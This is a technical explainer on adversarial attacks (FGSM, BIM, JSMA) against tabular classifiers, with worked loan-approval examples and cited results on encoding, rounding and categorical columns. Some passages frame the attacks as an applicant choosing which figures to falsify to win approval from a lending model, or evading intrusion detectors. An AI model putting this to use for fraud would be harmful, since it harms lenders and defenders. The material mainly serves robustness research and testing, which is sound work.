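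A fixed step can fail because the sign function discards the size of the derivative, so inputs move by α even when a much smaller move would be better. In the credit card example, a step of 0.05 takes the attack from (0.01, −0.10) to (0.06, −0.15), and the next step takes it back, so it alternates between these two points forever. With steps of 0.025, it reaches (0.035, −0.125), where both derivatives are positive, and continues to (0.2, 0.2). *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) applies two remedies to tabular data. It starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls, and it runs from both the original row and a random point.

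### The 2016 comparison on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues first compared BIM with FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using a standard classifier. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest ε, but larger values hardly lowered it further until ε passed 32. BIM fooled the classifier more often than FGSM when ε was below 48. Above that, BIM stopped improving, while FGSM continued to improve because its changes were destroying the image.

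Their follow-up paper, "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", gives figures for 1,000 images with ε = 16. The classifier's first choice was wrong on 65% of images under FGSM and 78% under BIM. The correct class was missing from its top five choices on 46% of images under FGSM and 76% under BIM.

Iteration made a much larger difference when the attack aimed for the class the model considered least likely. Kurakin and colleagues found that, at ε = 16, the one-step version reduced accuracy to 29.5% and the iterative version reduced it to 0.7%. They also trained a network on one-step examples, and it correctly classified 73.9% of new one-step examples but only 1.5% of iterative ones.

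### Printing and photographing the images

The paper that introduced BIM was mainly about whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after being photographed. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the photos and ran the classifier on them. They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of previously successful adversarial images that the classifier labelled correctly in the photos.

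Each setting used 102 images. One set of tests used randomly chosen images, and the other used only images where the attack had already worked and the classifier had at least 80% confidence in its wrong answer.

| ε (grey levels) | FGSM, random images | BIM, random images | FGSM, selected images | BIM, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 49.5% | 80.8% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 32.4% | 77.5% |
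| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 14.6% | 64.7% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 5.1% | 60.0% |

Printing and photographing the images undid BIM's changes more often than FGSM's at every ε. The samples are small, but the gap is wide for images selected because the classifier got them wrong with high confidence. Selecting these images made FGSM's changes more likely to survive the process and BIM's less likely. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks reach high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel changes that a camera easily disrupts.

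The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes BIM as the first method shown to work on printed paper. Both BIM and FGSM worked in that experiment, and FGSM's changes survived printing and photographing better. Attacks on tabular data don't involve photographs, but rounding values to whole numbers could similarly undo small changes.

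## The Jacobian saliency map attack: large changes to a few columns

JSMA limits how many inputs change, while FGSM and BIM limit the size of each change. Papernot and colleagues argued in 2015 that changing fewer inputs makes it much easier to attack data that is harder to edit than an image, such as a malware file. The same could apply to a loan form, since an applicant may find it easier to lie about one column than to adjust every column slightly.

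### The loop

JSMA aims for a particular class, so the attacker picks a target first. They also choose θ, the amount to add to each selected input, and Υ, the largest share of inputs that may change. With inputs scaled from 0 to 1, the attack runs like this:

1. Run the model on the current row, and stop if it predicts the target class.
2. Stop as well if the attack has used up Υ or has no inputs left to change.
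3. Compute the Jacobian at the current row.
4. Use the Jacobian to score the remaining inputs, singly or in pairs.
5. Add θ to the input or pair with the highest score, and clip the result to the range 0 to 1.
6. Drop any input that has reached 0 or 1, and return to the first step.

The attack never undoes a change, even if later changes make it unnecessary.

To compute the Jacobian, Papernot and colleagues differentiate the first hidden layer with respect to the inputs, then apply the chain rule forwards, layer by layer, to the class outputs. This requires a network without loops whose activation functions are all differentiable. Software usually works backwards from the outputs instead. CleverHans, an open-source attack library, runs one backward pass for each class, so a two-class model needs two passes however many columns the table has.

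The CleverHans and torchattacks libraries also drop an input sooner than the paper's algorithm does. With θ = 0.1, the original algorithm can raise the same income repeatedly until it reaches 1. The libraries drop an input after changing it once, so no input can move by more than θ.

### Scoring the inputs

Let aᵢ be the derivative of the target class's output with respect to input i, and let bᵢ be the sum of the derivatives of all the other class outputs. The saliency map for increasing inputs is

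score of input i = aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ ≥ 0 and bᵢ ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise

An input scores above 0 only if raising it would raise the target output and lower the other outputs in total. The product favours inputs that do a lot of both. For decreasing inputs, the signs are reversed:

score of input i = |aᵢ| · bᵢ if aᵢ ≤ 0 and bᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Each run uses only one of these maps, the first if θ is positive and the second if it is negative, so the original attack can't raise income and lower the debt ratio in the same run. The CleverHans code also mishandles negative θ. It correctly selects inputs that should decrease, but then subtracts θ from them, which increases them.

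### Why the attack searches for pairs

In their image experiments, Papernot and colleagues found that very few pixels passed both tests. They therefore scored pixels in pairs, so that one could make up for a small flaw in the other. For inputs p and q, the score is

−(aₚ + a_q) · (bₚ + b_q)

provided that the first bracket is positive and the second negative. In the paper's example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. The first fails because raising it would slightly raise the other classes, and the second fails because raising it would slightly lower the target. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, so the pair passes with a score of 26.55.

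With n inputs, JSMA scores n(n − 1)/2 pairs at every iteration. This is manageable for small images, but Carlini and Wagner couldn't run JSMA on ImageNet photographs, whose 299 × 299 pixels and three colour channels give about 36 billion pairs. Without the pair search, the attack's success rate fell dramatically.

Tables have far fewer pairs of inputs to search. The 105 encoded inputs of the Adult dataset give 5,460 pairs, compared with 306,936 for a 784-pixel image. Papernot and colleagues mention larger groups as a possible extension that would take more computation. For 105 inputs there are 187,460 groups of three, still fewer than the number of pairs they searched for each image.

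The limit Υ is more awkward on a small table. Each iteration changes two inputs, so the paper sets the maximum number of iterations to n·Υ/200, rounded down, with Υ in per cent. CleverHans also rounds down, but torchattacks rounds up. At the paper's setting of Υ = 14.5%, the results are:

| Inputs | Pairs | Iterations, rounded down | Iterations, rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 14 | 91 | 1 | 2 |
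| 105 | 5,460 | 7 | 8 |
| 784 | 306,936 | 56 | 57 |

A table with 14 inputs therefore gets one iteration under the original rule, so the attack can change only one pair of inputs. Rounding up gives it a second iteration, but it may then change four inputs, or 29% of the row, which is twice the stated limit. For the four-input loan model, the original rule allows no iterations. Two studies that report the same Υ on a small table may have run quite different attacks, so stating the number of inputs that may change is clearer.

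### The 2015 results

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits. They took 30,000 MNIST images and tried to make the network classify each one as each of the other nine digits, for 270,000 attempts. They set θ to +1, which raised every selected pixel straight to its maximum value. The attack reached the target class in 97.1% of attempts, and the successful ones changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. Each took less than a second.

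They chose θ = +1 because smaller values required changing more pixels, and Υ = 14.5% because higher limits hardly raised the success rate. In a smaller test of 9,000 attempts that lowered pixel values instead, only 64.7% succeeded, although the successful attempts changed slightly fewer pixels, 3.62% on average. Their explanation is that removing pixels removes information the network needs to recognise a digit.

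Some digits were also much harder targets than others. The increasing version had the most trouble producing a 1, probably because it can only add ink to an image. The attack could have the same problem on a table if the values in the columns that matter most to the target class need to decrease.

The paper also tested whether people could still read the digits. Participants recruited online correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits and about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of pixels changed, but only 71% of those with more changes. The 14.5% limit is therefore close to the point where people start to misread the images, which gives it some justification for MNIST. But the test doesn't show how many columns of a loan application a person could falsify before someone noticed.

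### The link with FGSM

JSMA and FGSM use the same information if the class outputs are softmax probabilities, even though JSMA has no loss function and its scoring rule looks quite different from FGSM's.

The probabilities always add up to 1. If raising an input increases the target's probability, it must reduce the total probability of the other classes by the same amount. The derivatives therefore satisfy bᵢ = −aᵢ, and the two tests in the saliency map become one. The score for increasing an input reduces to

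aᵢ² if aᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

The score for decreasing input i is aᵢ² if aᵢ is negative. Squaring doesn't change the order of the sizes, so JSMA picks the input with the largest derivative in the permitted direction.

A targeted FGSM attack lowers the loss −ln F_t, where F_t is the target's probability. The derivative of this loss with respect to input i is −aᵢ / F_t, where aᵢ is the derivative of F_t with respect to that input. F_t is the same for every input, so the gradient is the vector of the aᵢ multiplied by a negative constant. FGSM uses the sign of every entry and moves every input by ε, while JSMA picks the largest entry or two and moves only those inputs by θ. With two classes, untargeted FGSM takes the same step as targeted FGSM.

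*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) describes the connection more generally. By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's outputs, multiplied by the Jacobian. Every attack that uses a loss gradient therefore uses at least part of the Jacobian. In their scheme, an L∞ attack keeps the sign of every entry, and an L0 attack keeps the sign of the largest entry and sets the rest to zero.

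The pair search also becomes unnecessary. The score of a pair is now (aₚ + a_q)², so the best pair is the two inputs with the largest derivatives, which an attacker can find by sorting the inputs by derivative.

This also helps to explain why the version of JSMA in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox can work even though it ranks inputs by the target class's gradient and leaves out the other classes. In *Some question about computing the adversarial saliency map in JSMA attack*, the GitHub user HIT1180300227 pointed out the omission but reported that the attack still cut accuracy from 90% to 20% on statistical features from an intrusion detection system. A reply suggested that the missing terms might be small in many applications. If the model outputs softmax probabilities, their size doesn't matter, because they only repeat the information in the target's derivative.

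### Why the layer before softmax breaks the link

In their experiments, Papernot and colleagues took derivatives of the logits that go into softmax instead of the probabilities that come out, because softmax can produce extreme derivatives. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) shows that when a class's logit rises, its probability F rises at the rate F(1 − F), which is almost zero if F is close to 0 or 1. The LeNet network often gave the right digit a probability of 99% and the others less than one in a million, so a target digit's probability barely changes at first as its logit rises. Carlini and Wagner later found that the target's logit changes almost linearly on the way from an image to its adversarial version, which makes it a steadier guide than the probability.

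Logits don't add up to a fixed total, though, so an input can raise the target's logit and the others' logits at the same time. This means aᵢ doesn't determine bᵢ, and the map needs both tests. The paper's example of a pixel with a = 5 and b = 0.1 is possible only with logits, because with probabilities b would have to be −5.

Even an input that passes both tests may make the target less likely. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, show this with the derivative of the log-probability. If Z_j is the logit of class j, then

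∂ ln F_t / ∂xᵢ = (1 − F_t) · ∂Z_t/∂xᵢ − Σ F_j · ∂Z_j/∂xᵢ

where the sum runs over every class except the target. Each of the other classes counts in proportion to its current probability, but JSMA counts them all equally. Suppose a lender's model gives approval a probability of 0.30, refusal 0.69 and referral 0.01, and raising some column changes the three logits at these rates:

| Class | Probability | Derivative of logit |
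|---|---|---|
| Approval (target) | 0.30 | +1 |
| Refusal | 0.69 | +2 |
| Referral | 0.01 | −4 |

JSMA computes a = 1 and b = 2 − 4 = −2, so the column passes with a score of 2. But the formula gives 0.70 − 1.38 + 0.04 = −0.64, so raising the column makes approval less likely. The column passes the second test because raising it lowers the referral logit, but referral is already so unlikely that lowering its logit further would hardly matter.

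With two classes, this can't happen to a single input, because raising the target's logit and lowering the other one always helps. The tests can still reject useful inputs. If the two pixels in the paper's example came from a two-class model, raising either one would increase the target's logit relative to the other, at a rate of 4.9 for the first pixel and 5.5 for the second. The map would still reject both pixels unless it scored them as a pair.

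The result can also depend on how the model's logits are written. Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so the loan model gives the same probabilities whether the logits for approval and refusal are z and 0 or z/2 and −z/2. JSMA works normally with z/2 and −z/2. With z and 0, the refusal logit never changes, so b = 0 for every column and every score is 0. This could affect tabular classifiers in practice, because a two-class model often has a single output, which the person running the attack has to convert into two.

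Carlini and Wagner compared the logit and softmax versions of JSMA and found that neither consistently changed fewer pixels. On MNIST, with targets chosen at random, the attack changed 56 pixels on average using logits and 45 using softmax. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it changed 58 using logits and 110 using softmax. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) credits Carlini and Wagner with the softmax version, but they report that JSMA's creators had already used it in other work, on networks protected by defensive distillation.

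Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack needed only 16 pixel changes on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10. It starts by allowing every pixel to change and repeatedly excludes the pixels that contribute least, whereas JSMA starts with none and adds them. JSMA's failure to find a small set of changes is therefore weak evidence that no such set exists.

### The loan applicant

The target class is approval. The loan model outputs probabilities, so each score is the square of a derivative from the Jacobian in the first section.

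| Column | Derivative of approval probability | Score for increasing | Score for decreasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.64 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Debt ratio | −0.86 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Years in job | +0.21 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Late payments | −0.43 | 0 | 0.18 |

Suppose the attacker changes one column at a time and sets θ = −0.25. The debt ratio has the highest saliency score for a decrease, so the attack lowers it from 0.60 to 0.35. This adds 4 × 0.25 = 1 to z, which rises from −0.8 to +0.2, and the model approves the loan after one iteration. FGSM with ε = 0.1 reached the same z by changing all four columns.

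The original rule from the image experiments can only increase inputs, and it picks two at a time. Income and years in job have the largest positive derivatives, so with θ = +1 the attack sets both to 1. That gives z = 3 − 2.4 + 1 − 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.8 and an approval probability of 0.86. Υ must be at least 50% for this single iteration to run.

| Attack | Final z | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
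| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | +0.2 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| JSMA, one column, θ = −0.25 | +0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| JSMA, increasing pair, θ = +1 | +1.8 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The choice between the first two depends on what is hard for the applicant. If a loan officer checks each figure against a typical range, four changes of 0.1 may be safer. If the applicant needs a forged document for every false figure, one change of 0.25 is probably better. The total change is also smaller, 0.25 compared with 0.40, because the attack moves only the column with the largest weight.

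The third row is hard to defend on either ground. The applicant now claims the highest income and the longest employment in the data. Raising income alone to 1 would have been enough, with z at +1.0, but the pair rule changes two columns anyway. A person at the maximum of two columns is likely to stand out, whereas full-brightness pixels are common in images of digits. With encoded categories, adding 1 to a pair of inputs can also switch on two categories at once. *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (2022) notes that leaving most features alone could suit tabular data, but that JSMA has no constraints to keep the altered row valid.

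Changing fewer columns can also help when columns interact. In the credit card example from the previous section, FGSM with ε = 0.2 lowered the score from −0.30 to −0.40. JSMA with θ = 0.2 would raise only income, because income has the larger derivative. The score would reach +0.10, which is enough for approval. JSMA also computes a new Jacobian before it changes a second column, so it would use the correct sign for the number of cards. However, it can overlook two columns that only help when both change, if neither has much effect at the starting row.

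*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) studies a defence that trains networks to keep their Jacobian small, which increases the L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example. The paper concludes that this kind of defence works better against many small changes, as in FGSM, than against a few large ones, as in JSMA. A good result against FGSM therefore doesn't show that a model can withstand a large change to one column.

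### Later versions

Several later papers tried to free the attacker from having to choose a target and a direction. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) proposes two versions. The non-targeted one looks for changes that make the current class less likely. The maximal one also considers every target class and both directions at each iteration, and uses whichever pair scores highest. The algorithm as described in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* can also take a limit ε on how far each selected input may move, so an attacker can restrict both the number and the size of the changes.

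For a two-class table, the maximal attack is useful because it can choose whether to raise or lower inputs. On the loan model with θ = 1, it would lower the debt ratio and late payments to 0, which gives z = 2.2. But it still moves both inputs of a pair the same way, so it can't raise income to 1 and lower the debt ratio to 0 in a single iteration, which would give z = 3.4. Sheatsley and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring inputs one at a time, regardless of direction, and then moving the best one in the direction given by its derivative.

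If the user doesn't set a target class, torchattacks uses the next class in a list of ten. On a two-class model, rows in the second class would then get a nonexistent third class as their target, so the user needs to set the target explicitly.

Combey and colleagues changed the scores instead. Their weighted JSMA multiplies each non-target logit's derivative by that class's probability, which matches the log-probability formula above. In the three-class loan example, b becomes 0.69 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = +1.34, and the map correctly rejects the column. The weighting doesn't help with a two-class model, such as one that approves or refuses loans, because the weight is the same for every column and so doesn't change their ranking.

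Their second version, Taylor JSMA, may be more useful there. It also multiplies each derivative by how far the input can still move. Suppose an applicant's income is already at 0.95 and their years in job are at 0.20. The original map ranks income higher because its weight is three times as large, but raising it to 1 adds only 0.15 to z. Raising years in job to 1 adds 0.80, so Taylor JSMA would select years in job.

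The newest variant here deals with speed. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FastJSMA*, put the cost of each JSMA iteration at the order of M²·N for M pixels and N classes. They replace the full Jacobian with two gradients, one that suppresses the current class and one that promotes the others, and they change one pixel at a time. They also try steering the attack towards some of the likeliest wrong classes. Each attack in their CIFAR-10 test could change 8 pixels:

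| Attack | Success rate | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 7.6% | 0.003 ms |
| Non-targeted JSMA | 43.8% | 11.8 ms |
| Weighted JSMA | 51.6% | 8.6 ms |
| FastJSMA | 44.0% | 0.34 ms |

Weighted JSMA was the most successful of the four, which supports Combey and colleagues' argument for a ten-class problem. FastJSMA took 2.9% of the time JSMA did and also ran on ImageNet, where the other two ran out of memory. These savings matter much less for a table with two classes and 105 inputs, because the Jacobian has only two rows and the pair search is short.

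### The three attacks side by side

The table describes each attack in its original form. The row for cost counts one gradient as one backward pass through the model.

| | FGSM | BIM | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative used | Gradient of the loss at the original row | Gradient of the loss, recomputed at every step | Jacobian of the class outputs, recomputed at every iteration |
| Steps | One | A number set in advance | As many as it takes to reach the target class, up to the limit Υ |
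| Inputs changed | All with a nonzero derivative | All with a nonzero derivative | One or two per iteration |
| Distance limited | L∞ | L∞ | L0 |
| Usual goal | Any wrong class | Any wrong class, or the least likely one | A chosen class |
| Parameters | ε | ε, α and the number of steps | θ and Υ |
| Cost | One gradient | One gradient per step | One gradient per class plus the pair search, at every iteration |
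| Access needed | Model parameters, and a label or target | Model parameters, and a label or target | Model parameters and a target |
| Assumption about the model | The gradient keeps its signs over the whole step | The gradient is a good guide over each small step | A few inputs are enough to change the class, and the attack can find them one or two at a time |
| Assumption about the columns | A change of ε means the same in every column | A change of ε means the same in every column | Every column costs the same to change, however far it moves |

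## Units, whole numbers and categories: what encoding does to each attack

Goodfellow and colleagues justified a very small ε by pointing to the precision of an 8-bit image, which is the same for every pixel, but the columns of a table don't share a single precision.

Suppose the four columns of the loan example all start at 0 and have the ranges below, and that the lender records the debt ratio to two decimal places. FGSM with ε = 0.1 then makes these changes:

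| Column | Range | Smallest recordable change, scaled | ε = 0.1 in raw units | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $200,000 | 0.000005 | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Debt ratio | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Years in job | 40 | 0.025 | 4 years | 8 | 12 |
| Late payments | 10 | 0.1 | 1 payment | 3 | 2 |

An ε smaller than the precision of every column would have to be under 0.000005, and FGSM could then shift the score by less than 0.00005. In practice, ε for tabular data is therefore a guess about how much a person could misreport without getting caught.

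### How the scaler changes ε

Suppose the training data also includes one person who earns $2 million. Min-max scaling divides every income by 2,000,000, so ε = 0.1 allows a change of $200,000, and the applicant's $80,000 becomes 0.04. A retrained model can make the same decisions as before by giving income a weight of 30 instead of 3. But the absolute weights now add up to 37, so FGSM succeeds once ε passes 0.8 / 37, or about 0.022, compared with 0.08 before. The new model looks almost four times as fragile when judged by the smallest successful ε, even though both models make the same decisions.

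The extreme income changes which column JSMA selects. Debt ratio had the largest derivative under the old scaling. Under the new scaling, income's derivative is 7.5 times as large as debt ratio's, so a version of JSMA that can either raise or lower a column's values would start with income.

Standardisation is less sensitive than min-max scaling to a single extreme value. If 10,000 applicants have a mean income of $70,000 and a standard deviation of $30,000, adding the $2 million income raises the standard deviation to about $35,700. The change in income allowed by ε = 0.1 then rises from $3,000 to $3,570, whereas under min-max scaling it grew tenfold. Even without the extreme income, ε = 0.1 means $3,000 under standardisation and $20,000 under min-max scaling, so two studies that report the same ε may have tested perturbations of very different sizes.

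Several extreme values can distort standardisation too. *Compare the effect of different scalers on data with outliers*, by RV, Lemaitre and Unterthiner in the documentation for the scikit-learn software library, uses Californian housing data in which average household size is mostly between 0 and 6 but exceeds 1,200 in some blocks. Min-max scaling squeezes the ordinary values into 0 to 0.005, so an ε of 0.01 would allow a change of about 12 people per household. Standardisation puts them between −0.2 and 0.2, while most median incomes in the same table fall between −2 and 4. An ε of 0.1 is then a quarter of the ordinary range for household size and a sixtieth of the ordinary range for income.

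One way around this is to measure changes in percentiles. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022) warn in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* that a single tolerance can mislead when columns have different distributions, so they let each value move by a set number of percentiles of its own column. With ε = 0.1, an income at the 60th percentile could move anywhere between the 50th and the 70th, and one extreme income would hardly affect those limits.

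This works less well for columns with few distinct values. Suppose 70% of applicants have no late payments and another 15% have one, which puts an applicant with one late payment at the 85th percentile. Moving down ten percentiles reaches the 75th, where the value is still one, so the attack can't remove the late payment.

### Whole numbers

Late payments come in whole numbers, and half a payment is 0.05 on the scaled column. If ε is below 0.05, rounding to the nearest whole number always restores the original value, however many steps BIM takes. In general, a whole-number column with range R can change only if ε is at least 1/(2R):

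| Column | Range | Smallest ε that can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 40 | 0.0125 |
| Lending Club sub-grade | 34 | 0.0147 |
| Late payments | 10 | 0.05 |
| Any yes/no column | 1 | 0.5 |

For standardised columns, the standard deviation takes the place of R.

Rounding away one small change can undo the whole attack. An applicant who matches the one in the example except for a debt ratio of 0.50 has z = −0.4. FGSM with ε = 0.045 raises z to +0.05, which is enough for approval. But the altered row has 9.8 years in the job and 2.55 late payments. Rounding the years up to 10 adds 0.005 to z, while rounding late payments back to 3 subtracts 0.09, so z ends at −0.035 and the loan is refused.

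No valid row within that limit would have succeeded. Late payments can't change, years in job can rise by only one, and the best possible score is −0.06. The unrounded attack therefore makes the model look more vulnerable than it is.

Rounding can also take a value past the limit. With ε = 0.06, late payments fall from 3 to 2.4, which rounds to 2, a scaled change of 0.1. An attacker who has to respect ε should round towards the original value instead. Late payments then can't change until ε reaches 0.1.

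BIM's result depends on when values are rounded. Longari et al. (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, attack detectors that monitor a car's internal network, and they clip and round after every step so that each message remains one the network could carry. On the loan data, if α were 0.02, rounding after every step would stop BIM from changing the number of late payments, because each step moves it by a fifth of a payment and rounding reverses the change. Five such steps followed by a single rounding would remove one late payment.

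Rounding matters less for images when the changes are large compared with a grey level. Carlini and Wagner note that it rarely affects FGSM at ε = 0.1, which is about 25 grey levels. The same ε is only one late payment. Rounding has more effect on attacks that search for very small changes. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) tested 20 open-source image attack tools and found that converting the results back to whole pixel values reduced the success rate of 14, in some cases from 100% to 10%.

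Of those 14 tools, only FGSM could avoid the problem through its settings. FGSM moves each pixel by exactly ε unless it clips the result, so an ε equal to a whole number of grey levels produces valid values. Finding such an ε is harder for a table. An ε of 0.1 happens to work for every column of the loan example, but if the table also included Lending Club's 35 sub-grades, the smallest ε that would give whole numbers in both the sub-grade and late-payment columns would be 0.5.

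JSMA with θ = ±1 moves each selected column to one end of its range, so it avoids fractions as long as the column's minimum and maximum are whole numbers. A smaller θ can produce fractions. For example, θ = 0.25 changes the number of late payments by 2.5.

### Why FGSM and BIM can't switch a category below ε = 0.5

To turn an altered one-hot block back into a category, the usual method is to take the largest entry. Under an L∞ limit of ε, the active entry can't fall below 1 − ε, and no other entry can rise above ε. For another category to catch up, we need

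ε ≥ 1 − ε, so ε ≥ 0.5

At exactly 0.5 the attack can at best produce a tie, so a clear switch needs a larger ε. The proof uses only the limit, so it applies to FGSM, BIM with any number of steps, and PGD from any starting point. If the one-hot inputs are also standardised, the threshold is at least 1, because the standard deviation of a 0/1 input is never more than 0.5.

Even a large ε doesn't guarantee that FGSM will switch a one-hot feature to another category, because the gradient's signs have to lower the active entry and raise another. If they raise two others, FGSM turns (1, 0, 0) into (0.4, 0.6, 0.6) at ε = 0.6. The two new categories tie even if one would help the attacker far more, because the sign function discards the gradient's magnitude.

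The model still responds to the fractions before decoding removes them. Suppose the loan model gives renting a weight of −1, a mortgage 0 and owning +1, with the constant adjusted so that the original applicant, who rents, still scores −0.8. FGSM with ε = 0.07 adds 0.70 to the score through the numeric columns and 0.14 through home ownership, which it changes to (0.93, 0, 0.07). No real row can have that value, but the score reaches +0.04 and the model approves the loan. After decoding, the applicant is a renter again and the score is −0.10. Rounding the whole-number columns raises it to −0.035, which is still a refusal. Claiming to own a home, a change FGSM missed, would have raised the score by 2 and secured the loan on its own.

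The threshold also matters in real data. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, ran FGSM and PGD at ε = 0.3 against three models trained on the Adult census data. Neither attack changed race, sex or marital status in any of the 6,513 rows. DeepFool, which has no fixed limit on each change, altered race in 648 rows when it attacked the neural network. The paper describes FGSM and PGD as incapable of changing these columns, which is true at ε = 0.3 but wouldn't be above 0.5.

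*TabAttackBench* reports results that seem to contradict this. With ε again given as 0.3, FGSM and BIM modified 40–52% of the categorical inputs on logistic regression and 0–1% on neural networks, while PGD modified about 50% on every model. The two sets of results are compatible if the benchmark counts any change to an encoded input as a modification. The vector (0.7, 0.3, 0) would then have two modified inputs, although it still decodes to the original category. The near-zero figures for neural networks suggest that the categorical inputs received no gradient, since FGSM would otherwise have changed many of them.

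The paper suggests that PGD's projection helps it move between categories, but PGD's random start is a simpler explanation. Random noise moves about half of the zeros below 0 and the rest slightly above it, and clipping then returns the negative values to 0. The settings behind the PGD figures are also in doubt, because the benchmark reports an average L2 distance of 4.42 for PGD on one Adult model, but moving all 105 inputs by 0.3 gives only 3.07.

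### How JSMA activates two categories

JSMA can move an input from 0 to 1, so the threshold doesn't apply to it, but it treats each input in a block separately. Suppose an applicant with a mortgage has the block (0, 1, 0), and JSMA with θ = +1 selects the input for renting. The block becomes (1, 1, 0), which describes someone who both rents and has a mortgage. If the pair search selects both inactive inputs, the result is (1, 1, 1). With θ = −1, the attack can instead produce (0, 0, 0), which represents no category.

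Taking the largest entry doesn't reliably repair these rows, because the result of a tie depends on the order in which the categories are listed. In (1, 1, 0) two entries tie, and software typically picks the first, which is renting, so the attack's change survives. If JSMA had selected owning instead, the block would be (0, 1, 1), and the same rule would restore the mortgage.

The original JSMA cannot switch a one-hot block from one category to another, whatever the value of θ. If θ is positive, the active input stays at 1 and another input can rise to 1 at most, which leaves two active. If θ is negative, the active input can fall to 0 at most, which leaves none active. A switch needs one increase and one decrease within the same block, so it requires a version of JSMA that can do both, and that version must select both inputs.

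Under a distance limit, switching categories also counts as a large change. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that going from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0) always covers the same large L2 distance, while a numeric column can move by a small amount. That distance is √2, or about 1.41, roughly seven times the 0.20 that FGSM needed to change all four columns of the loan example.

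### Repairing a row and testing it again

The simplest repair comes after the attack:

1. Convert the scaled numbers back into raw units.
2. Round the whole-number columns.
3. Replace each one-hot block with a single category.
4. Encode the repaired row again and run the model on it.

The last step is essential because an attack that succeeded before the repair may fail after it, as both loan examples did. The attacker can then search for a nearby input that works. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images and, where necessary, changed one pixel at a time until the attack worked again. This search never failed for their attacks. It may fail more often on tables, where each row has fewer values to adjust and the gaps between allowed values are larger.

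Some repairs designed for other data don't suit one-hot blocks. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) adds rounding to a multi-step FGSM for data in which each 0/1 input records whether a file has some feature. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) describes two common methods of rounding. Deterministic rounding turns values of 0.5 or more into 1 and the rest into 0, while randomised rounding turns 0.7 into 1 with 70% probability.

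Deterministic and randomised rounding both give valid values when each input can be 0 or 1 regardless of the others, but they may not in a one-hot block. Deterministic rounding turns (0.4, 0.6, 0.6) into two active categories. Randomised rounding of (0.7, 0.3, 0.3) leaves exactly one active category only 47% of the time. In about 13% of draws, it switches to a different single category. FGSM followed by ordinary decoding could never do this at ε = 0.3, but the switch requires a change much larger than ε.

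A better approach is to swap categories as a unit. If g_old and g_new are the loss derivatives for the active category and a possible replacement, the linear approximation predicts that the swap will change the loss by

g_new − g_old

The attacker can rank every swap this way using a single gradient. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) describes HotFlip, a text attack that uses the gradient to estimate the effect of each flip and then searches for the combination with the highest loss. In the home-ownership example, the derivatives of the score would correctly predict that switching from renting to owning raises it by 2. In a neural network, a swap may be too large a change for a linear approximation to be accurate, so the attacker still has to run the model on the new row.

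With tabular data, the attacker can often try every swap of one category for another within a single column. The eight categorical columns of the Adult data become 99 inputs, so any row has 99 − 8 = 91 such swaps, and testing them all takes 91 runs of the model. The number of combinations grows quickly when several columns are swapped at once, so the gradient ranking becomes more useful there.

Dyrmishi and colleagues describe another method that lets categories take continuous values during the search. Its loss also accounts for uncertainty between categories and the number of edits. The researchers conclude that small changes to existing attacks may be enough in many cases, but categories often need special treatment.

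### How often attacks produce impossible rows

Alatwi and Morisset (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, reviewed 61 papers on attacks against intrusion detection and found no formal standard for what makes an altered row valid. Their minimum requirements include valid one-hot blocks and decimal values within their allowed range.

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often attacks meet requirements like these. They trained a neural network with three hidden layers on NSL-KDD, a standard set of network connection records, using min-max scaling and one-hot encoding. They then altered only the malicious records, using FGSM, BIM, PGD, JSMA and three other attacks. A row counted as valid if its binary columns held 0 or 1, each categorical column had exactly one active category, and the protocol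 allowed the service and status flag. Up to 80.3% of the adversarial examples were invalid.

They then tested the examples on other models, before and after removing the invalid ones. The table gives their severity scores, which are higher when an attack does more damage:

| Model | FGSM before | FGSM after | BIM before | BIM after | JSMA before | JSMA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 36.09 | 1.61 | 51.84 | 1.70 | 36.32 | 25.55 |
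| Decision tree | 32.56 | 2.26 | 45.33 | 2.35 | 36.99 | 23.29 |
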